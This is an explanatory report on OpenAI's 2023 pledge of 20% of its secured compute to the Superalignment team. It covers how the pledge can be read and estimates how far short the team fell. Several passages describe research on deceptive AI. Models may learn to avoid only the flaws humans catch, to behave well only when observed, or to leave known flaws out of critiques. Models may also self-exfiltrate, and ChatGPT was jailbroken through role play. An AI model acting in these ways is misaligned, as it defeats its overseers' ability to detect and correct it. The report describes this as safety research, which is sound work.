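# OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its secured compute to superintelligence alignment, and whether it was kept

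## The Superalignment team and why it needed computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, a research group that would work on how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem, which it aimed to solve within four years. Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team, and people who had worked on or with it said it had received only a small fraction of the promised computing power. OpenAI replied that the promise covered safety work across the whole company and that it was still honouring it.

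### OpenAI in mid-2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By mid-2023 a nonprofit board still governed it, but a for-profit arm sold access to its models and took outside investment, mostly from Microsoft. When Microsoft announced a further investment in January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's leaders would effectively hand over control to Microsoft until OpenAI had earned enough to pay the money back. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, in March 2023. It needed its computers to serve ChatGPT's users, train the next models and do research.

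Compute is the industry's word for computing power used to train, run and study AI models. People measure it in chips, chip-hours, electrical capacity or money. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), specialised chips that carry out many simple calculations at once.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. OpenAI used "superintelligence" to mean AI much more capable than humans, and distinguished it from artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, explained in its newsletter for lay readers that AGI does well at a wide range of tasks, as humans do, while superintelligence has a much higher level of ability. Nobody had built a superintelligent system in 2023, but OpenAI wrote that one could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

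### Why human supervision would fail

The standard way to align a chatbot in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of several answers from a model they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. The method had worked better than its inventors expected. In one of OpenAI's experiments, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger.

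OpenAI argued that it needed a new team because this success would not last. RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and they will not reliably manage that with systems much smarter than they are. Jan Leike, who co-led the team and co-wrote an early paper on RLHF, explained the problem in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Human feedback trains a model to avoid the mistakes that humans find, so the model could equally well learn "don't write bugs" or "don't write bugs that humans find". The difference hardly matters for a short chat answer, but it matters a great deal for a body of code too large for any reviewer to check in full, because the feedback has rewarded the flaws that reviewers miss. In the worst case, a supervisor sees the same behaviour from a system that acts on its users' intentions and one that does so only when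 observed.

This was a forecast about systems that did not yet exist. Leike's evidence from existing models was more modest. For example, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse to help with crimes, yet users could get that help by framing the request as role play. This shows that the developers could not predict what a model would learn from its training, though it does not show that supervision will break down.

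### The automated alignment researcher

OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do the team's own work, rather than work out directly how to align a superintelligence. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he did not know how to do that and that perhaps no human alive could work it out. The team reasoned that aligning the next generation of models is much easier than aligning a superintelligence. If human researchers can do it, so can an aligned system about as capable as they are, and that system can align the generation after it, and so on. At each step, the researchers need enough confidence in the current system to trust its work on the next one.

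In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, Leike described automating tasks rather than whole jobs. The system would first take over some tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to try next, and people would focus on the rest. Leike wanted the automated share to reach 99% or 99.9%. The last percentage points matter because, if human time is the only bottleneck, a staff that does 1% of the work itself gets through a hundred times as much as before, and one that does 0.1% gets through a thousand times as much.

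Filan objected that a machine able to do alignment research has to be creative, make plans and understand very well how AI systems go wrong, and that such a machine may already be dangerous. In that case the team would have to solve the hard problem before it could get any help with it. Leike replied that small, well-defined tasks would supply most of the value and that a system needs no long-term goals to do them. The team could also measure dangerous skills separately, such as how well a model could copy itself out of the company's servers. Filan countered that choosing the next experiment seemed to require some view of the whole project. Leike answered that people could put that context into the instructions and judge each suggestion on its merits. But he granted that nobody knew in which order the skills would appear, so the team was betting that models would become useful for research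 before they became able to corrupt it.

Leike expected models that could do machine-learning research to appear whether or not OpenAI built them, and he saw the team's job as making such a model trustworthy enough to use. The team was not trying to build the most capable research system it could.

### Three steps in four years

OpenAI divided the work into a training method, a way of validating the result, and a stress test of the whole procedure.

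The method had to provide a training signal on tasks that people find hard to judge. One approach, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people evaluate AI. In its simplest form, one model writes code, a second model critiques it, and a person checks whether the bug described in the critique is real. This is far easier than finding the bug unaided. The approach assumes that checking work is easier than doing it, and Leike thought this was also true of alignment research.

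The critic might leave out flaws, and the team had a way to measure this risk. Researchers take a sound piece of code and a copy with a planted flaw, and train a model to tell the two apart. They then ask a critic built from the same underlying model to describe any problems, and count how often it mentions the flaw. The difference between the two success rates is called the "discriminator-critique gap". A large gap means the model has information about flaws that its critiques leave out.

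The other approach to training was to study generalisation, meaning how a model behaves on cases outside its training. Researchers might train a large model only on the questions a small model gets right, then test it on the rest. The small model's limits stand in for a human supervisor's.

Validation required evidence that had played no part in training, because a model could learn to pass a test it had been trained on. OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model (interpretability). Its researchers had already started by using GPT-4 to write an explanation for each neuron, or basic computing unit, in the much smaller GPT-2. Leike admitted that the explanations were mostly not very good. The procedure was appealing because it could cover an entire network without a person examining each part.

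For the stress test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. Leike emphasized that these models should have harmless goals, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. He compared the exercise to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand.

The deadline was mid-2027. Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would work, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it to align superintelligence. He described four years as an ambitious target that the team might still meet, and one that would be useful even if AI advanced quickly. The timetable also depended on other people's progress, because the team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not capable enough to help much. To succeed by OpenAI's standard, the team had to convince the machine-learning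 and safety communities that the problem was solved. If the team missed its goal, Leike said, it would have to tell the public.

### Turning compute into alignment

Much of this work consists of repeatedly training and running large models. The critic, each deliberately misaligned model and the model that spots planted flaws must all be trained separately. A technique that works on a small model must be tested again on the largest one, because the worry is about the largest models. Leike also hoped to train two versions of the automated researcher by different methods, so that each could check the other's answers.

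The team also preferred methods that improve with more compute. Leike told 80,000 Hours that simple ideas run at very large scale had produced most of the headline advances in AI over the previous decade, and he expected the same to be true of alignment to some extent. An overseer can generate many critiques and keep the best, and an automated interpretability method can run over every part of the biggest model. Most importantly, once an automated researcher exists, its owner can get more research by running more copies. Leike told Filan that the aim was to "turn compute into alignment", and gave this as the reason for OpenAI's 20% commitment. He did not expect the human staff to pass a hundred within the four years, and expected the growth to come from what he called "millions of virtual people".

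A later experiment at Anthropic, a rival AI company, gives a sense of what such labour might cost. Nine automated researchers built on its Claude model worked on a problem close to OpenAI's generalisation question, that of how to make a model trained without reliable answers perform as well as one trained on correct ones. The method that people had tuned closed 23% of the gap between the two models. The automated researchers closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. That was for one well-chosen problem, whereas Leike had talked of automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week if AI progress became very fast. If a working year is 2,000 hours and an hour of the machine's work equals an hour of a person's, a thousand years of work would cost $44 million at Anthropic's price. Doing that much every week would cost about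 $2.3 billion a year. Prices change and the comparison with human hours is rough, but the estimate gives an idea of why a team of a few dozen people might want a large share of a company's chips.

In 2023, most of the team's need for computing power was still to come. Leike said the team had nothing ready to run at scale and might need much less than the amount pledged, or a lot more. A programme like this uses modest amounts of compute while researchers are looking for methods, and large amounts once they have found them.

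### The leaders and the staff

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, co-led the team with Leike and made its work his main research focus. Leike did his doctorate under the machine-learning theorist Marcus Hutter and worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before joining OpenAI in early 2021 to head its alignment work.

The team grew out of an older alignment group with two halves. One half had worked on OpenAI's current models. After ChatGPT's success, that work spread to other teams, and Leike estimated that it came to involve more than a hundred people. The other half had studied problems that future models might pose, and the Superalignment team took over that work. Most of the older group joined the new team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Time later described the new team as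 the most ambitious of OpenAI's three safety teams.

The Superalignment team was never large. Leike counted about 20 people in July 2023 and thought there might be 30 by the end of the year. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that the team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it.

### Chronology

- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team and the 20% pledge.
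- 17 May 2024: Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has dissolved the team, according to Fortune (2024); Sutskever and Leike leave the company the same week.
- July 2024: A group of US senators asks OpenAI whether it will honour the pledge.
- August 2024: OpenAI answers that the 20% is for safety work across the whole company.
- April 2026: The New Yorker publishes an investigation into the trustworthiness of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as reported in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).
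- July 2027: The four years end.

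## What the promise said and how it could be read

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in its announcement of 5 July 2023. At the top of the page, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged the same share of the same compute "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The announcement does not specify a number of chips, a timetable for providing them or a rule for counting them.

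The pledge leaves room for disagreement about how much compute OpenAI promised and who was to have it. OpenAI may have promised one-fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 (the fixed-amount reading) or one-fifth of whatever compute it has at any time (the share-of-total reading). That compute may have been reserved for the Superalignment team (the team reading), or OpenAI may be able to count safety work anywhere in the company (the company-wide reading). Either reading of the amount can be combined with either reading of the recipient.

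### A fifth of what

OpenAI used the words "to date" in both sentences, which fixes the base at July 2023 and mostly settles how much compute it promised. Reading the pledge as a share of OpenAI's total compute as it grows means ignoring those words. The difference between the two readings widens with that growth. If OpenAI doubled its compute, the fixed fifth would be a tenth of the total, and if it had ten times as much, a fiftieth.

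The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out the same month, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, that a fifth of the compute secured so far was different from a fifth of future compute, "given the inevitable growth in available compute". Mowshowitz still thought the amount was "far in excess of anyone's expectations".

The meaning of "secured" is less clear. A company might use the word for chips it owns, machines it rents or hardware it has ordered but not yet received, and OpenAI did not define it in the announcement. Soon afterwards, Leike told AXRP that it meant "everything we have access to right now" plus everything for which OpenAI had placed purchase orders, and he gave 80,000 Hours the same definition. He gave it in conversation, but he co-wrote the announcement, so it is good evidence of what OpenAI meant. Under this definition, the base is larger than the set of machines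 running that month, and part of the promised fifth may not have been delivered yet. The base excludes anything OpenAI only hoped to buy later. The definition does not specify how to compare older chips with newer ones, or what happens to the base if a supplier cancels an order.

Filan asked Leike whether OpenAI would keep to roughly the same proportion as it obtained more compute, and Leike answered that "it depends how things go". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, passed on a sceptical listener's worry that OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities, meaning what its models can do, much faster than its investment in alignment, and that a fifth of the compute secured so far could end up looking small. Leike did not dispute the arithmetic. He said that the right comparison was with earlier investment in alignment, and that by this measure the pledge was "not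 just like a 3x, but a lot more than that". He did not endorse the share-of-total reading in either of these early interviews.

Later in the same interview, Leike complicated his answer to the listener by saying that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, alignment work would have to grow in proportion. A fixed amount of compute would not allow for that growth. Leike expected to ask for more if needed, and was "pretty confident" that a team with a good plan for using more compute could make a strong case for getting it. He was predicting how OpenAI's leaders would respond, and they had not promised to provide more.

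### For the team or for the problem

At the top of the announcement, "this effort" comes just after the name of the new team and its two leaders, so a researcher considering applying would naturally conclude that the compute was for the team. But the sentence opens with "To solve this problem within four years", so it can equally be read as listing the team and the compute as two separate ways to solve the problem.

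The later sentence favours this broader interpretation, because in it OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem itself. OpenAI then called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to scaling them up and deploying them.

Leike explained the pledge in the same way. On AXRP, he first said that the compute was for "this effort", then rephrased this as "the effort of aligning superintelligence". When Wiblin suggested that the new team must have an extremely large amount of compute per person, Leike replied that the compute was "allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team". For example, the Superalignment team might develop a method, and another team that was better at running things at scale might then use much of the compute. The strict team reading therefore goes further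 than either the announcement or Leike, its co-author.

It was still reasonable to expect the team to control most of the compute at first. The Superalignment team was the only group OpenAI named as working on the problem, and in Leike's example another team got involved only once there was a method to hand over. He also talked about how "we" would spend the compute and have to "go back and ask for more" if it ran out. This explains why the team's members might have felt entitled to a particular share, though none of it guaranteed them one.

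The company-wide reading, which OpenAI adopted in August 2024, has less support in the text. The "many teams" were to contribute to superintelligence alignment, not to safety in general. OpenAI also wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. That sentence is about the team's work, not compute. But OpenAI had dedicated the compute to one problem and listed these others separately, so it is hard to see how testing ChatGPT for bias could count towards the 20%.

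Leike made a similar distinction to 80,000 Hours. He said that stopping jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what its developers trained it to refuse) and monitoring for abuse were important but belonged with the ChatGPT product. His own project was about "alignment problems that we don't really have yet". His remark about a more than threefold increase also suggests that existing safety work didn't count toward the pledge, since if it had, meeting the pledge might not have required any increase.

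Leike told AXRP that if his team did its job well, its methods should help to align GPT-5, the planned successor to GPT-4, and he saw this as a way of checking whether the research was useful. An experiment on GPT-5 could therefore be both product safety work and superintelligence research. The text of the pledge best supports a reading between the team and company-wide ones, in which the compute was for aligning superintelligence, whichever team used it.

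### Four years without a schedule

"Over the next four years" gives the pledge an end date, July 2027, but no schedule for the compute due before then. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source familiar with the team's work who complained that there had never been clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The source said nobody told the team whether it meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or a varying amount that might be 1% or 2% for the first three years, with most of the compute coming in the fourth.

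These schedules are very different. The table below assumes that each percentage is a share of what the compute secured by July 2023 could do in one year, and that the varying schedule adds up to 20%.

| Schedule | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total, as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 5% a year | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Most in the fourth year | 1% to 2% | 14% to 17% | 20% |

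On this assumption, a steady 20% comes to four times as much compute as either alternative. The confusion is possible because "compute" can mean a set of machines or the amount of work they do. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its machines for four years, the researchers would have 20% of the capacity every year, whereas a fixed number of chip-hours would gradually run out. The two descriptions can refer to the same amount, because a fifth of the machines, running continuously, does 5% of the whole fleet's four-year output each year. A promise of "5% a year" would therefore also need to specify whether it meant 5% of one year's output or of four years' output.

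Leike said of the compute on AXRP that the team wanted to "spend it wisely and not squander it". That sounds more like a budget than a permanent share of the machines, though a casual remark is weak evidence. The research was also likely to need most of its compute in its later stages, and some of the hardware was still on order.

A schedule with most of the compute at the end would therefore have been defensible, but also convenient for OpenAI. The company could have provided 1% a year until July 2026 without falling behind schedule. Waiting would also have saved money. GPUs keep getting more capable, as Leike pointed out to 80,000 Hours, so a fixed amount of computing becomes cheaper to supply. OpenAI dissolved the team before the first year was over, and all of Kahn's sources said that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. That would clearly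 breach a promise to give the team 20% every year, but not, by itself, a promise to provide most of the compute in the fourth year.

The word "dedicating" is also ambiguous. It could mean that OpenAI would use a fifth of the compute on alignment, or that it would keep that much available. Leike seems to have had the second meaning in mind, since he said the value of the commitment was that "there will be compute to do this" if the research called for it. If so, OpenAI could have kept its word even if some of the compute went unused. The better test would be whether the company approved worthwhile requests up to the promised total.

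### How the wording changed as people repeated it

Leike, who co-wrote the pledge, was the first to shorten it in public. In a series of posts announcing the team, which Mowshowitz reproduced, he wrote that OpenAI was committing "20% of its compute to date", leaving out "secured". A later post began "20% of compute is not a small amount", without specifying which compute. He called the pledge the largest investment in alignment ever made and thought it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then.

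Some journalists specified that the pledge was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had already secured. AIwire quoted Leike's shorter version but gave the full version in its own reporting, and The Decoder wrote of "20% of today's secured computing power".

Gulf News, however, reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute power "it has secured over the next four years", and the South China Morning Post printed almost the same sentence. The wording is nearly identical to OpenAI's, but without "to date", the four years seem to describe when OpenAI would obtain the compute, and a reader could easily take the promise to include everything it bought up to 2027.

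The entrepreneur Liron Shapira also changed the recipient of the compute, writing in a July 2023 opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, that the company would dedicate "20% of its compute resources to its superalignment team". Someone who knew the pledge only from this article would expect one team to get a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, though OpenAI had not written that.

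Even careful accounts varied in how they described what the 20% was a share of. Wiblin introduced the 80,000 Hours interview by referring to 20% of OpenAI's "computational resources", then read out the exact wording a few minutes later. Kahn described the base as "then-available computing resources" in one paragraph and as OpenAI's "computing power" in the next. Taken literally, "then-available" is narrower than Leike's definition, because it excludes hardware on order. Kahn used the precise base, OpenAI's secured compute as of July 2023, when reporting what the sources had confirmed.

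### Ordinary drafting or useful vagueness

Much of the vagueness has an innocent explanation. The announcement was partly a job advertisement, in which OpenAI three times invited researchers to apply. The project was just starting, and OpenAI wrote that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". The team's needs were still unknown, so a year-by-year schedule would have been largely guesswork. It was also prudent to promise a share only of the compute OpenAI had already secured because, as Filan suggested, the company did not necessarily know how much more it would get.

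Leike's openness in the interviews supports this explanation, because people trying to exaggerate a promise do not usually admit its limits. When asked, he declined to promise that the pledged compute would grow with the company, and he said it would not necessarily all go to his team.

OpenAI chose the figure partly for the impression it would make. Filan asked why the company had settled on 20% and not 5% or 80%. Leike answered that the number had to be large enough to make it "clear that we are serious", but that with a much larger one, people might doubt whether OpenAI could spare that much compute while still training state-of-the-art models. He did not mention any estimate of what the planned experiments would require. Nobody seems to have arrived at 20% by adding up the team's needs, which helps explain why there was no metric. Because the figure was meant partly to show seriousness,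 OpenAI gained much of the benefit as soon as it announced the pledge, whatever it later decided about timing and accounting.

The failure to define the promise, which Kahn's source complained about, is harder to explain as ordinary drafting. A company can reasonably leave a schedule out of a public announcement, but a research team needs to know how much compute it can plan to use. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, so it had about three chances to settle the question during the team's ten months. Only one anonymous source made this complaint, and the failure could have been neglect rather than strategy. Either way, the uncertainty worked in OpenAI's favour, because the company controlled the compute and could decide later what counted towards the 20%.

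## How much computing power a fifth would have been

OpenAI has never published how much compute it had in July 2023. The nearest figures came two and a half years later from its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These figures are the electrical power the machines can draw (a gigawatt is a billion watts), and they cover everything OpenAI did with its computers, including answering ChatGPT's users.

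The research group Epoch AI, which estimates how much compute the leading AI companies use, treats these as year-end figures in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts in either direction. This matters most for the smallest figure, OpenAI's 0.2 gigawatts, which could have been anything from 0.15 to 0.25. A fifth of that is about 40 megawatts, give or take 10.

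To compare the readings, this example treats capacity at the end of 2023 as 100 units of 2 megawatts each. Friar's later figures are then 300 and 950 units. There is no figure for the compute "secured" by July 2023, so the example assumes that it was also 100 units. OpenAI was running less than that in July, but Leike counted hardware on order as secured, and much of what OpenAI had ordered by July probably arrived by December. If capacity was already tripling every year, about 58 units were running when OpenAI made the pledge and the other 42 were on order.

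### What growth does to a fixed amount

OpenAI owed 20 units throughout if the pledge meant a fixed amount, and a growing number if it meant a share of total compute. The capacities in the table are Friar's, and the other figures are calculated from them and the assumed 100 units.

| End of year | Capacity (published) | Total in units | 20 units as a share of the total | A fifth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
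| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100 | 20% | 20 units |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 300 | 6.7% | 60 units |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | 950 | 2.1% | 190 units |

After two years the two readings differ by a factor of nine and a half, and the gap is still widening. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI infers that capacity will more than triple over the year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* still estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year. At that pace, OpenAI's total compute would pass 2,800 units at the end of 2026 and reach roughly 4,900 in July 2027, when the four years run out. The 20 units would then be 0.4% of the total.

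A unit-year is the work one unit does in a year of continuous running. Assuming steady growth between the known points and tripling after 2025, OpenAI's machines could do about 4,400 unit-years of work between July 2023 and July 2027. Under the most generous version of the fixed-amount promise, twenty units running throughout would do 80 unit-years. OpenAI could therefore have kept that promise in full while using only 1.8% of its compute over the four years to align superintelligence.

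### The team's ten months

Four people who worked on or closely with the Superalignment team told the New Yorker that it actually had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, in a passage Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI #16*. Comparing that share with the pledge requires OpenAI's total compute between July 2023 and May 2024, which is also unpublished. If the total tripled each year at a steady rate, it would have been 58 units at the start and about 150 when OpenAI dissolved the team, with an average of just under 100. The team would then have had one or two units on average, or between 0.85 and 1.7 unit-years over its ten and a half months.

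What it should have received by then depends on the schedule, which OpenAI never specified.

| Reading | Due by 17 May 2024 | Reported share, as a fraction of what was due |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units in every year | 17.4 unit-years | 5% to 10% |
| A fifth of the growing total | 17.0 unit-years | 5% to 10% |
| 5 units a year | 4.3 unit-years | 20% to 40% |
| 1 to 2 units a year, most in the fourth year | 0.9 to 1.7 unit-years | roughly all of it |

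The top two rows are almost the same because OpenAI's total compute during the team's lifetime averaged about what the company had secured at the start. Whether the fifth should grow with the company therefore makes little difference for that period, though it matters a great deal for 2026. On either reading, the team received at most a tenth of the compute it was promised.

The schedule makes far more difference to the shortfall. If OpenAI owed 5 units a year, the team was short by about 3 unit-years rather than 16. OpenAI would still have broken the pledge, because the team received less than half of what was due.

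The reported share roughly met the schedule that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year, which began in July 2026. The 14 to 17 units left for that year are about half a percent of the compute OpenAI can expect to run in it. So the "bulk of the commitment" would have been a smaller share of OpenAI's compute than the team reportedly had in its first months, when its members were complaining of a shortage.

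If OpenAI had kept the team and continued to give it the reported share of a growing total, the team would eventually have received the promised compute. At 2%, it would have received 20 unit-years, the whole promise on the 5-units-a-year reading, by about March 2026. At 1%, it would have reached that amount in the autumn. By July 2027, it would have received between 44 and 88 unit-years, and the top of that range would also satisfy the reading of 20 units every year. The team no longer exists, and this calculation relies on projected growth, but it shows how weak a promise of a fixed amount becomes when a company triples its compute every year. The team was short of compute in 2023 and 2024, when a unit was a hundredth of everything OpenAI had.

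All these comparisons count only the compute the team received. Any compute that other groups at OpenAI spent on aligning superintelligence would reduce the shortfall on every reading of the pledge except the strict one that counts only the team's compute, but nobody has published an amount.

### A fifth of the machines that serve ChatGPT

The amount of compute that was free for research doesn't change the sums above, but it does affect how much the company would have sacrificed. In July 2024 the software developer Willison (2024) quoted a press report, based on one person with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI was renting servers from Microsoft equivalent to 350,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, an older model, and that about 290,000 of those were running ChatGPT. A fifth of that cluster would be 70,000 chips, but only about 60,000 were not being used for ChatGPT. On these numbers, OpenAI would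 have had to stop all its other research and take chips away from ChatGPT to give alignment a fifth.

The spending figures suggest that the choice was less stark. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, with $1.8 billion going to running models for users and $5 billion to training and research. Part of the $5 billion is an estimate, because the press had reported research compute of $1 billion after spreading the cost over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. The figures also came from September documents that included projections for the last quarter. But the figures fit what is known of OpenAI's revenue, and the cluster described in the July report may not have included the machines that trained new models.

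If compute was divided like spending, a fifth of the total would have been 27% of the compute for research and training. The team's reported share would have been between 1.4% and 2.7% of that research and training compute. Because OpenAI was growing, the fixed 20 units would have taken only about 15% of research and training compute over all of 2024. That would have been a serious sacrifice for a company racing to train its next model, but far from impossible.

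Friar's figures also probably leave out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own products, such as its Azure cloud service. Epoch AI thinks this may have been up to a quarter as much again. Including it would raise the base from 100 units to as many as 125, and the fifth from 20 to as many as 25. However, OpenAI could not have moved those machines to research, so it is hard to call them secured.

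### If "secured" includes what had not arrived

The assumed base of 100 units stands for the machines running in July 2023 plus several months of deliveries. Counting only the running machines would reduce the base to 58 units and the pledge to about 12. The team's one or two units would then be 9% to 17% of the pledge, if OpenAI owed that amount from the start.

If OpenAI had instead already signed for all the compute it would be running at the end of 2024, the base would be 300 units, a fifth of it would be 60, and the team's share would fall to between 2% and 3%. There is no evidence that its orders extended that far ahead, but large orders often do, and Friar wrote that "securing world-class compute requires commitments made years in advance."

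OpenAI could not have handed over 60 units in the summer of 2023, though, because it had only about 58 in all. The sensible rule would be to hand over a fifth of each order as it arrived. Under that rule, a fixed promise would work like a share of the total until the last order arrived, and then stop growing. So the more undelivered hardware "secured" covers, the closer the fixed-amount reading comes to the share-of-total reading.

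A more recent deal shows how far a company's contracted capacity can exceed what it is running. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a site with more than five times the capacity it had been using at the end of 2025, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. A campus is not the same as the chips inside it, and part of its power may go to cooling. The lease would have added nothing to a pledge that counted only working machines, but if OpenAI had repeated its pledge that month and counted the lease, a fifth of that contract alone would have been 2 gigawatts, slightly more than everything it was running eight months earlier.

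### Old chips and new ones

Newer chips can do more computation per watt than older ones, so gigawatts alone don't show how much computing power a company has. Epoch AI therefore converts capacity into H100-equivalents, based on how many simple calculations per second each type of chip can theoretically do. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. One of Nvidia's later GB200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100s but needs only about 1.4 times the power.

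Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing power at 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By this measure it grew roughly seventeen times in two years, compared with nine and a half times according to the power figures. OpenAI has not disclosed its mix of chips, so Epoch AI inferred it from what Nvidia was selling. The likely range for the 2025 figure is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

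Counted this way, a fifth of the 2023 stock is about 20,600 H100-equivalents. That amount is 5.3% of the total after one year and 1.2% after two, instead of 6.7% and 2.1%. A fifth of the stock at the end of 2025 would have been nearly 350,000 H100-equivalents.

Whether the pledge meant machines or calculations also affects what OpenAI would have had to hand over. A promise of machines would have been simple to keep, because the company reportedly rents most of its chips on contracts lasting several years and could have set aside a fifth of its 2023 fleet until 2027, though those machines would have grown steadily more outdated. OpenAI could have kept a promise of calculations with newer hardware. About 8,100 GB200s could do the work of the original fifth using about 17 megawatts instead of 40, and 17 megawatts was less than 1% of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025.

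Counting every chip alike overstates the compute the team had during its ten months. A researcher on the team told the New Yorker that most of its compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster. As an illustration, if the 1% to 2% was a share of chips or of power, and the team's hardware did a third as much work per unit as the company's average, the team would have had the equivalent of between a third and two-thirds of a unit. That is about a tenth of what was due at 5 units a year, and less than was due even on the schedule with most of the compute at the end. If the people who gave the estimate had already allowed for the quality of the chips, no further deduction is needed, but nobody has said whether they did.

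### The pledge in dollars

The New Yorker described the promised compute as "potentially worth more than a billion dollars". Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check. Epoch used $2 an hour as the typical price of renting an H100 in 2024, within a range of $1.50 to $3. At $2, running 20,600 H100s costs about $360 million a year, or $1.4 billion over four years. Across the full price range, the four-year cost is $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion.

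The magazine's estimate therefore fits a fifth of the machines held for the whole four years. Spread out at 5 units a year, the pledge would have been worth about $360 million in total, and less than $1 billion at any price in that range. These figures don't show what OpenAI intended, but the billion-dollar figure assumes the more generous schedule. The calculation also assumes that the price stayed at its 2024 level.

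If the pledge meant a fifth of OpenAI's total compute, the sums are much larger. A fifth of its compute spending would have been about $1.4 billion in 2024, $3.3 billion in 2025 and $10 billion of the $50 billion planned for 2026. The total is nearly $15 billion, not counting the last months of 2023 or any of 2027.

If the team received the reported 1% to 2%, it used between $16 million and $31 million worth of compute before OpenAI dissolved it, at $2 an hour and with no discount for old chips. A fifth over the same months would have cost about $310 million, and 5 units a year about $78 million.

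## What the team received, by the accounts of those involved

OpenAI has never published how much compute it gave the Superalignment team. The evidence comes from people who worked on or close to the team, most of whom would speak to reporters only anonymously. They agree that the team got far less than a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but disagree about when the shortage began.

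### Quarterly budgets and flex requests

According to the people who spoke to Kahn, OpenAI gave each team a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. Researchers who needed more before the next budget meeting could request "flex" compute, meaning GPU capacity beyond their team's budget. The Superalignment team had a regular budget and repeatedly asked for flex compute.

The sources said senior managers routinely rejected these requests. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives took part in the decisions, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Kahn did not report who set the quarterly budget, which was probably the more important decision because flex compute only supplemented that budget.

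The refused flex requests matter because, according to the same sources, the Superalignment team's total budget never came close to a fifth of OpenAI's secured compute. The refusals alone do not show that OpenAI broke the pledge. Spare capacity runs out, and a company short of GPUs has to refuse many requests from every team. If the Superalignment team had already been using a fifth of the secured compute, OpenAI could have refused all of the team's flex requests and still kept the pledge.

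They also bear on the most lenient version of the promise, in which OpenAI only had to approve worthwhile requests up to the promised total. The sources said the team had far less compute than promised and still could not get more. But they did not say how many requests the team made, why requests were refused or how other teams fared, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the rejected experiments were worthwhile.

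As far as anyone has reported, the team competed for compute every quarter with the groups training OpenAI's next models. Nobody has described a reserve set aside for alignment, or a rule that the team's budget had to rise towards 20%. In 2023 Leike had expected to argue for extra compute if the pledged amount ran out, but by these accounts the team had to argue for the pledged amount too.

If OpenAI's quarters follow the calendar, it announced the team a few days into a quarter. The first budget it could have drawn up with the pledge in mind would then have covered October to December 2023, and two more would have followed before it dissolved the team. A slow start in the summer would have been easy to excuse, but it is harder to explain why three budgets in a row left the team so far short.

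### What Leike wrote when he left

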